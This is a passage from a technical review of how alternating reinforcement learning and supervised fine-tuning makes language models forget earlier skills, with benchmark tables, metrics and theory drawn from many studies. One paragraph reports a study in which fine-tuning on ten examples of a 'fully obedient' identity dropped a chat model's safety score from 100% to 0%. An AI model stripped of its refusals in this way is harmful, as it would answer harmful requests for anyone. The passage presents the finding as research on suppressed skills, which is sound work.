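| Qwen2.5 Coder (7B) | Further pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (7B) | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 18.7 |
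| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 54.8 |
| s1.1 (32B) | Reasoning, small dataset | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 32.2 |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | Reasoning, large mixed dataset | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 38.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Reasoning, large code dataset | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Reasoning, large maths dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 14.6 |

Most losses are modest, and the largest follow training on a lot of data from one field. The results in the culture column call for some caution because that category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

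Harmon et al. found no systematic difference in forgetting between models trained with SFT and those trained with RL, whereas Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. found in controlled experiments that SFT causes more forgetting. The released models that Harmon et al. compared also differ in size, starting point and data, which could easily hide an effect of the training method. Some pairs span several training phases, so comparing only the first and last models can't show which phase caused a loss.

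### Pass@1, pass@k, entropy and untrained tasks

Pass@1, the average success rate of a single response, measures reliability. Pass@k measures how much the model can solve given several attempts, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, and RL raises its success rate on one to 100% but lowers it on the other to 10%. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 55%, but pass@8 falls from 99.6% to 78%. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, cite earlier studies in which RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k by narrowing the range of solutions. In a cycle, a fall in pass@k also means that rejection sampling will find correct solutions to fewer hard problems for the SFT data.

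Pass@k is of little use on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}).$$

The entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens is 0.69 nats, and at odds of 99 to 1 it is 0.06. Engineers can track entropy on any prompt without an answer key, so it is an easy way to detect early that the model's responses are narrowing. But entropy is low whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong, and a model that only varies its wording can have high entropy while always using the same method.

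None of these measures covers skills outside the test prompts, so researchers also need a suite of tasks that the training did not target. Chen and colleagues compared the gain on the trained task with the drop on the others. Both are needed because a model that has learned little will usually have forgotten little. In their SFT runs, a small learning rate reduced forgetting, but even with more passes over the data, the model never matched the performance on the trained task that a larger rate achieved. To compare two methods fairly, researchers therefore need to measure forgetting at the same level of new skill.

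The suite should include subjects far from the training data. In Harmon and colleagues' comparison, models trained narrowly on maths or code lost most in areas such as culture, liberal arts and general knowledge. KL divergence from the base model takes less work to measure and can warn of losses, but it doesn't identify which skills are at risk. Sheng and Lu looked for signals to predict which individual answers an update would make wrong, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. On harder maths and on code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same response helped more often. No signal worked best on every task, so there is still no good substitute for rerunning the questions on the updated model.

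### Solutions found and later lost

Scores at the start and end of a phase also miss skills that appear and vanish in between. Li and colleagues call this temporal forgetting. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 4,000 maths problems, saved eight checkpoints of each, and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint had answered correctly but the last one got wrong. They also fine-tuned the same models on correct solutions from a larger model. The results for the general 7-billion-parameter model:

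| Test | Training | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | RL | 39.7 | 58.7 | 19.0 |
| OlympiadBench | SFT | 40.1 | 55.8 | 15.7 |
| MATH-500 | RL | 73.8 | 89.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500 | SFT | 69.8 | 86.6 | 16.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | RL | 33.8 | 74.7 | 40.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | SFT | 25.3 | 81.4 | 56.1 |

On OlympiadBench, the RL model had solved nearly a third of the problems it finally got wrong at some earlier checkpoint. The GPQA figures are much weaker evidence because each question has four options, so guessing at eight checkpoints would produce at least one right answer 90% of the time. Even on written-answer maths, each checkpoint gave only one answer per problem, so the model will seem to lose and regain the ability to solve a problem that it can solve about half the time.

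A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Li and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over all eight. Spreading them raised the chance of at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC (another US competition) and 4 on AIME 2025. With the same number of attempts, the earlier checkpoints must have been better at some problems than the final one. However, the gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only about six problems.

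Qin and colleagues followed individual problems during GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. They call a training problem mastered when every sampled response is correct. In later checks on mastered problems, 269 of 1,275, or 21%, produced at least one wrong response. GRPO already computes each problem's success rate, so tracking it takes almost no extra computation.

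Some of that apparent decline is also due to chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 90% yields eight correct responses out of eight only 43% of the time, so it could pass one check and fail the next. The count of problems "once solved, now wrong" also tends to rise with the number of checks, even if the model stays the same. Testing one frozen checkpoint repeatedly would show how much of the increase to expect from chance.

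*Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the Reliable Change Index, a measure from clinical psychology, to single questions. The method samples each question repeatedly before and after an update, then divides the change in success rate by its standard error. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a reliable change. With an ordinary standard error for proportions, a fall from 12 to 8 correct responses out of 16 gives a ratio of 1.5 and could be noise, while a fall from 12 to 6 gives 2.3. On a test of 1,000 questions, about 50 would cross the threshold by chance.

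### Lost or suppressed

A reliable fall in a score can mean that the model has lost the skill or that it has stopped using it. A little training may bring back a skill the model has stopped using, but the model has to relearn one it has lost.

The easiest way to check whether a model has really lost an ability is to change the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues tested models specialised for code without any examples in the prompt, forgetting looked severe. One reason was that a model might answer a question about US presidents with a block of code, and the automatic marker couldn't find the answer inside it. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when they put a few worked examples in the prompt.

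If prompting fails, researchers can retrain the model on a handful of examples. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests it did not answer harmfully, fell from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%, which suggests that the model had kept most of what it had learned about harmful requests. However, refusing is a simple behaviour, and the same ten examples might also teach it to a model without safety training, so testing such a model would be a useful control.

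Zheng and colleagues' other experiment rules out this kind of relearning. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so correct answers had to come from knowledge already in the weights. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model as it stood after 150 steps on the new people, and to 96% when they retrained it as it stood at the end of that training.

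Knowledge that seems forgotten can be recovered without any old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a small model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned new ones, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. Subtracting this shift removed the collapse and left only the erosion. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. Recovery through further training was less dependable. It occurred when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products whose type hinted at the manufacturer.

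Suppression can also turn into loss if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more steps. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to the later deterioration was inversely proportional to its square. A skill that is easy to recover after one cycle may therefore be unrecoverable after many.

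### Tracing a loss to one phase

To find out where in a cycle a skill disappeared, engineers can score three checkpoints on the same questions: before RL, after RL and after SFT. The most informative patterns are these:

| Before RL | After RL | After SFT | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Lost during RL and not restored |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Lost during SFT |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Lost during RL, restored by SFT |
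| Wrong | Right | Right | Gained during RL and kept |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Gained during RL, lost during SFT |

Success rates over repeated samples measure losses and gains across a cycle better than single answers do. Suppose a model's success rate on a question falls from 95% to 60% during RL, then to 40% during SFT. If any rate above 50% counts as correct, the whole loss appears to come from SFT, although 35 of the 55 points were lost during RL.

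Timing alone doesn't establish the cause, because RL may leave a skill intact but easier for SFT to damage. The way to check is to branch the run and leave out one phase:

- **Without RL.** Engineers fine-tune the pre-RL checkpoint on the same SFT data. If it loses the same questions, SFT can cause the loss without any change that RL made to the weights. The trajectories still come from the RL model, however, so removing its influence completely takes another branch, in which the pre-RL checkpoint generates them.
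- **Without SFT.** Engineers start the next RL phase directly from the previous RL checkpoint and give it the same number of steps as the full run. They compare the two runs after this RL phase, since scores straight after SFT are poor predictors of later RL gains.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) applies part of this design to the step from SFT to RL. It scores successive SFT checkpoints and starts a separate RL run from each. Accuracy on problems unlike the training data peaked partway through SFT and then fell, even as the training loss kept improving. Scoring only the final SFT checkpoint would have missed this peak. RL runs started from a range of intermediate checkpoints recovered part of the lost accuracy, but performance on familiar problems fell somewhat.

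An extra SFT branch with a smaller learning rate, trained to the same score on the new task, would help separate the effect of the training method from that of update size. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) shows that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer. It proposes that these larger updates overwrite what RL taught, and that the effect might reverse if RL made the larger updates.

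## What the reinforcement learning phase does to earlier skills

SFT changes the weights more than RL does, so it is the first likely cause to consider when a model loses skills during a cycle. But RL updates the same weights and can also damage earlier skills. In direct comparisons, models have usually lost less of their earlier ability from RL than from SFT on responses from another source. Researchers disagree about why, and most of their experiments used small models and short runs. RL also tends to narrow the range of methods a model uses, which may not show up in an average score.

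### Comparing the two at the same level of new skill

In the best-known comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, which controls a robot arm from images and instructions, to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay close to the base model had to come from RL itself.

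The SFT runs used the same prompts, but the responses came from other models, so SFT was off-policy from the start. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions, GPT-4o answered the chemistry questions, and an older robot model supplied the demonstrations. In an alternating cycle, the SFT data come from a recent version of the model itself, so these results don't show how much SFT would make the model forget in that setting.

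To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept only those for which no other run did better on the new task without forgetting more.

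As performance on the new task improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly moved with RL but fell with SFT. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep drop in the old scores. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some earlier ability at first, then lost it quickly as accuracy on the new task neared its peak. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so a lower learning rate is unlikely to explain RL's advantage. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, though the researchers did not repeat the RL runs at the larger sizes.

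### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. Such a search takes hundreds of runs, so they built a toy version of the problem with a small three-layer network. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2 and 8 are all correct. The old task was to classify pictures of clothing.

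The SFT labels followed an arbitrary convention, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL could settle on any correct answer. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a similar situation in a linear classifier and shows that SFT can cause forgetting even when every label is correct, because fitting an arbitrary preference among correct answers can shift the boundaries between categories.

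For each candidate, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to forgetting and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. These are some of the results from the toy task:

| Change from the base model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(base ‖ trained), on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ base), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two output distributions | 0.80 |
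| Weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Unweighted weight change | 0.34 |

RL runs and SFT runs with two different labellings all lay on the same forward-KL curve. The fit was weaker in the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$), and the researchers attribute the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. The fit also pools RL and SFT runs, so part of it may reflect the difference between the methods rather than the effect of KL within either one.

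Measuring this divergence requires no data from old tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a large shift on a new task should disrupt unrelated skills.

Two more tests in the toy task support the idea that the target distribution matters more than the algorithm. In one, the researchers computed an "oracle" label distribution, the closest to the base network's among those that are always correct. It keeps the base network's preferences among the correct digits and excludes the wrong digits. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other, they ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and the result matched RL's trade-off between the two tasks within noise.

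Both results are encouraging for the SFT phase of a cycle, which also trains on filtered outputs from an RL model. But each answer in the toy task is a single digit, and the researchers did not run either test on a language model.

### Why RL might stay close to the base model

The proposed explanation starts from the minimum-KL property of rejection sampling, which has a short proof. Let $p$ be the current policy on one prompt, $S$ the set of correct responses and $p(S)$ the success rate. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct responses,

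$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first term is zero only if $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the current policy with wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Rejection sampling produces this same distribution.

With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy-gradient step moves the model towards that filtered distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as a repetition of two operations, filtering the current policy and then fitting the closest policy in the family $\Pi$ that the model can represent:

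$$q_t = \pi_t(\cdot \mid S), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \pi).$$

Under certain conditions, the sequence of policies provably converges to the one that minimises $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ among all representable policies that are always correct, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy.

To see what this means, suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Three trained models could all reach 99% accuracy:

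| Algebra / trial and error / wrong | Reverse: KL(trained ‖ base) | Forward: KL(base ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% / 19.8% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The theorem predicts something like the first row, which preserves the 4-to-1 ratio between the correct methods. SFT on a dataset of trial-and-error solutions would produce something like the third row.

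The theorem requires strong conditions, including a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1, and an exponential family of policies that includes one that is always correct. Neural networks generally don't form such a family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that every policy in the family gives every response some probability, but a policy that is always correct gives wrong responses none, so the result can at best describe a limit that training approaches. Each fit also has to be nearly exact, whereas RL in practice takes one small step before sampling again.

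Small updates can still erode an earlier skill. In a simple softmax policy, a policy-gradient step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so algebra's score would rise four times as fast as that of trial and error. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that without a KL penalty such a policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. In the example, the result would look like the second row, which is still much closer to the base model than the third, although a method that worked has almost disappeared.

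The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL predicted forgetting best. In the toy task the difference in fit was small, and in the example both divergences rank the three models in the same order. But a bound on reverse KL does not guarantee a bound on forward KL, which can keep rising after reverse KL has levelled off.

In theory, RL protects old behaviour better when its target explicitly includes that behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone does not ensure. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model with two clusters of outputs, one old and one new. If RL minimises the reverse KL to a target containing both, the best solution preserves the old cluster, and the training signal that could disturb it shrinks exponentially as the distance between the clusters increases.

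### Negative examples and reward variance

RL differs from SFT in more than the source of its data. It also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and this could be what protects earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors on the chemistry task with four training objectives:

| | Only correct responses | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own samples** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
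| **Responses from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct samples an advantage of 1 and ignores wrong ones. SimPO raises the probability of correct responses relative to wrong ones from another model. Forgetting depended on the source of the data, as 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO and SimPO much like SFT. Negative examples therefore made little difference on this task. *Retaining by Doing* also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

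In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on seven question-answering tasks in turn. The average fall from a task's best score to its final score was 10.4 points with SFT, 2.3 with GRPO and 2.1 with RLOO, another RL algorithm. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, SFT reduced the score from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3. But RL didn't always protect general knowledge, as a third RL algorithm, ReMax, lowered the score to 35.4.

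The comparison favours RL in some respects. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high. On questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2% and GRPO only to 41.3%, so the models had not learned the new task equally well. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed the average score, but the runs without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart them several times from earlier checkpoints.

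Lai and colleagues explain RL's advantage by the variance of its reward. They define the risk of an update, $\mathcal{R}$, as its size in the directions that matter most to old tasks, and derive

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\right] = \text{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E},$$

where $g_{\text{RL}}$ and $g_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two updates and $\mathcal{E}$ is an error term. With a reward of 0 or 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25, and at a success rate of 90% it is 0.09. RL updates should therefore be much gentler.

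The argument that variance limits forgetting fits GRPO poorly, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance in the formula. RLOO doesn't do this division, so the formula applies to it more directly. Yet models trained with the two algorithms forgot similarly small amounts. Variance might limit forgetting in some RL algorithms, but it can't be the main reason that GRPO causes so little.

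Another experiment fits the theory badly. Lai and colleagues removed prompts the model never solved, arguing that these would produce noisy updates. This cut the data by about half, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

### Smaller updates with less overlap

RL updates for different tasks may also interfere with each other less. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared training on a mixture of tasks with training on the same tasks in stages. The tasks were maths, science, logic puzzles and programming, and the models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average change from the starting model, in points, on six benchmarks:

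| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a mixture | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| SFT in stages | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| RL on a mixture | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| RL in stages | +10.2 | +7.5 |

SFT thus did harm only when the tasks came one after another. Models learned more from RL than from SFT in both arrangements, so RL's better retention can't be the result of learning less.

In a related experiment on the smaller model, Zhu and colleagues measured how training on each task changed the weights. The average SFT update had a length of 7.4, compared with about 0.03 for RL. They also computed the cosine similarity between updates for different tasks, which is zero when two updates are at right angles. The similarity was about 0.00001 for RL and at least 0.1 in magnitude for SFT.

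Their explanation is that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so whatever the responses to a prompt have in common cancels out and only their differences affect the weights. They prove that the variation within each group limits the interference between two RL tasks. For SFT, the limit depends on the full size of the gradients. These are upper limits, so the SFT result allows large interference but doesn't show that it will occur.

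A merging experiment shows more directly that the RL updates for different tasks were largely separable. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model on each task and added all the weight changes to one copy of the original model. With RL, the combined model retained 94–95% of the single-task models' performance, compared with 65–67% for SFT. Leaving one task's RL update out of the sum reduced the score on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised the others by 0.6.

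It is still doubtful that RL causes little forgetting because advantages cancel within groups. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, even though its advantages don't sum to zero. Updates at right angles to each other also don't make skills independent. In Zhu and colleagues' own results, RL on maths alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's science score by 7.6 points.

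Some researchers have suggested instead that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a compact number format common in training. It stores so few digits that a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and rounding erases much smaller updates. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues also call RL updates sparse, but they count a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001, so any sufficiently small update will look sparse.

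### Preserved circuits

Another possibility is that RL preserves more of a model's circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They considered only attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. After two passes over a set of science questions, the SFT model retained 59.0% of the heads in the base model's circuit, and the RL model retained 72.5%.

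The RL model started from the SFT model, so the two methods were not compared from the same starting point. If the difference is real, it suggests that RL after SFT can bring some of the original heads back into use, which would matter for training that alternates the two.

The evidence that these heads support earlier skills is thin. The researchers located the circuits with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, and the paper reports that RL preserves earlier skills without giving scores for them. Chance also accounts for much of the overlap between circuits, because each model's circuit included about half of all heads. In a separate count of shared heads, the SFT circuit retained 52% of the base circuit and the RL circuit 68%, compared with 46% and 51% expected for random sets of the same sizes. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would show how much the results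 vary without further training.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model forgot less than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger. They computed KL on prompts from the earlier tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction concerns KL on the new task, so the result does not directly contradict that prediction.

### When on-policy data are not enough

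The largest published difference between RL and SFT comes from a study of robots. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model on a sequence of simulated manipulation tasks with GRPO. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction made of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

The method worked well, so they removed one ingredient at a time. Forgetting here is the average fall in success on a task after the model has moved on to others. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

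| Setup | Final success on trained tasks | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| SFT instead of RL | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| RL without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| RL with a 12-million-parameter network | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Replacing RL with SFT brought back almost all of the forgetting. But RL without LoRA also failed badly, as did RL on a small network. The small network's forgetting score looks moderate only because it counts losses from the point when the model has just learned each task. By then, training on earlier tasks had already destroyed much of the network's original ability.

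Hu and colleagues propose that LoRA protects earlier skills by preventing very uneven changes across layers. The total size of the change may matter as much. A larger LoRA correction, with about the same average rank as the full update, produced only 0.6 points of forgetting, but it was also a tenth of the full update's size by one standard measure. The learning rate is another possible cause of forgetting to rule out, because a rate that suits LoRA can be too high for updating all the weights. Lai and colleagues updated every weight with RL and saw little forgetting, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

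Training a model on its own samples also doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the base model. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes its own responses, but a copy of it that sees extra context determines what it learns from them. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that this can move the model further from the base, measured in reverse KL, than is necessary to reach the same success rate.

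Models that drift equally far can also forget different amounts. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares SFT, on-policy distillation and RL runs whose outputs had moved almost equally far from the starting model. SFT retained 83% of earlier performance and distillation 95%, while RL lost 0.2 percentage points on average. The measure of drift was not KL, so this doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' result, but it shows that a single distance can miss important differences in forgetting.

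One possible explanation is how the drift is spread over tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies a cluster of tokens in SFT data that contradict the model's confident predictions. Such conflicts are rare in the model's own outputs. When the researchers left these tokens out of the SFT loss, general abilities declined much less. This fits the evidence for on-policy data, because a model rarely samples a token to which it assigns very low probability.

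### Narrower outputs and losses in untrained skills

A model can stay close to its base model during RL and still lose some of its abilities. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every other task. Whether RL harms an untrained skill therefore depends on the model and data as well as the algorithm.

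RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on maths raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues then examined how the Qwen model reached its answers before and after RL. They collected 16 responses from each version to 240 questions and used a language model to group them by strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model's responses used three strategies, while all 16 responses after RL used binary search. However, 12.7% of the RL model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Those strategies may not be new, because 16 samples would miss many strategies that the base model uses rarely.

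When RL and SFT alternate, filtering the model's outputs for correct answers can't restore a strategy that the model no longer samples, so the next SFT phase may make the model even less likely to use it.

Cheng and colleagues' theory links this narrowing to the losses in untrained skills. In their simplified model, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favoured on similar problems and $\mathcal{M}$ the ones that work on a new problem. With a KL penalty close to zero, the probability of choosing a valid strategy after RL becomes

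$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}.$$

Suppose that on an untrained task, the base model tries algebra 50% of the time, listing every case 30% and geometry 20%, and only listing cases works. If RL favoured algebra and listing cases equally and eliminated geometry, the chance of choosing the working method would rise from 30% to 37.5%. If RL favoured only algebra, that chance would fall to zero. RL can therefore improve one untrained skill and suppress another. In this example, RL changes how often the policy uses each strategy, so a lost skill may still be recoverable.

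Much less is clear about how these effects develop over a long RL phase. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one pass over each dataset, whereas R1-Zero's RL phase lasted 10,400 steps. In Qin and colleagues' run, apparent losses kept accumulating after average accuracy had levelled off, so waiting until the score stops improving to end RL may be too late. But Cheng and colleagues cite work in which prolonged RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. No comparison has yet tracked both new and old skills through an RL phase as long as R1-Zero's.

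## What fine-tuning on the model's own trajectories does to earlier skills

After an RL phase, a model may solve a problem mostly by one method and only occasionally by another. The SFT phase that follows can teach only what appears in the sampled trajectories, and the rarer method may be missing from them by chance. Suppose a model asked to prove a theorem gives valid proof A with probability 0.30, valid proof B with probability 0.10 and wrong proofs with probability 0.60. Removing the wrong proofs raises A's share to 75% and B's to 25%, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 1.

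A dataset holds only a few responses per prompt, however. If engineers keep four correct ones, the chance that none of them is B is

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32.$$

The chance depends heavily on how many responses they keep and how rare the method is:

| Correct responses kept | Chance of missing a method with a 25% share | Chance of missing a method with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 32% | 81% |
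| 16 | 1% | 44% |

When B is missing, the data contain only A, so a model that fitted them exactly would stop producing B. Fitting these data also requires a larger change, with a KL divergence from the data to the model of 1.20, compared with 0.92 for the full filtered distribution.

This example simplifies real training in several ways. A short SFT phase doesn't fit its data exactly, so B would become less likely rather than disappear. The model also doesn't learn each prompt separately. B still makes up a quarter of the data when averaged over many prompts, and those examples may preserve the method on prompts where it is missing. Real responses run to thousands of tokens, and the same method can be worded in many ways. Most importantly, the example covers only the prompts in the dataset, so it doesn't show what happens to other skills that share the same weights, such as translation or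 refusing harmful requests.

### Losses after training on self-generated data

Experiments on small models show that those other skills can get much worse. Chen and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on a set of maths problems and two safety tests. The "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the "drop" is the average fall on the rest.

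They compared three kinds of training, with two passes over the data in each SFT run. In ordinary SFT, the correct responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In "Self-SFT", the model wrote five responses to each prompt before training began, and the researchers kept every correct one. In RL with GRPO, the model wrote five new responses per prompt at each step. The drops for the two smallest models, in percentage points, were:

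| Model | Trained task | Self-SFT | SFT on the larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT closely resembles the SFT phase of a cycle that continues from the RL checkpoint. In half of these comparisons, it caused more forgetting than SFT on another model's responses, so self-generated data alone did not reliably protect earlier skills.

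The losses in a real cycle may be smaller. An RL checkpoint already solves many of its training prompts, so fitting its filtered responses requires less change than it did in these untrained models. The two small models also had a learning rate 20 times that of the larger ones, and higher rates caused more forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think. This is consistent with the idea that choosing settings only for performance on the new task makes SFT look worse than it has to.

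Results for the two larger models help to separate forgetting from the amount learned. The table includes REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that doesn't compare each response with its group. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop:

| Model | Trained task | SFT on the 70B model's responses | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
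| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

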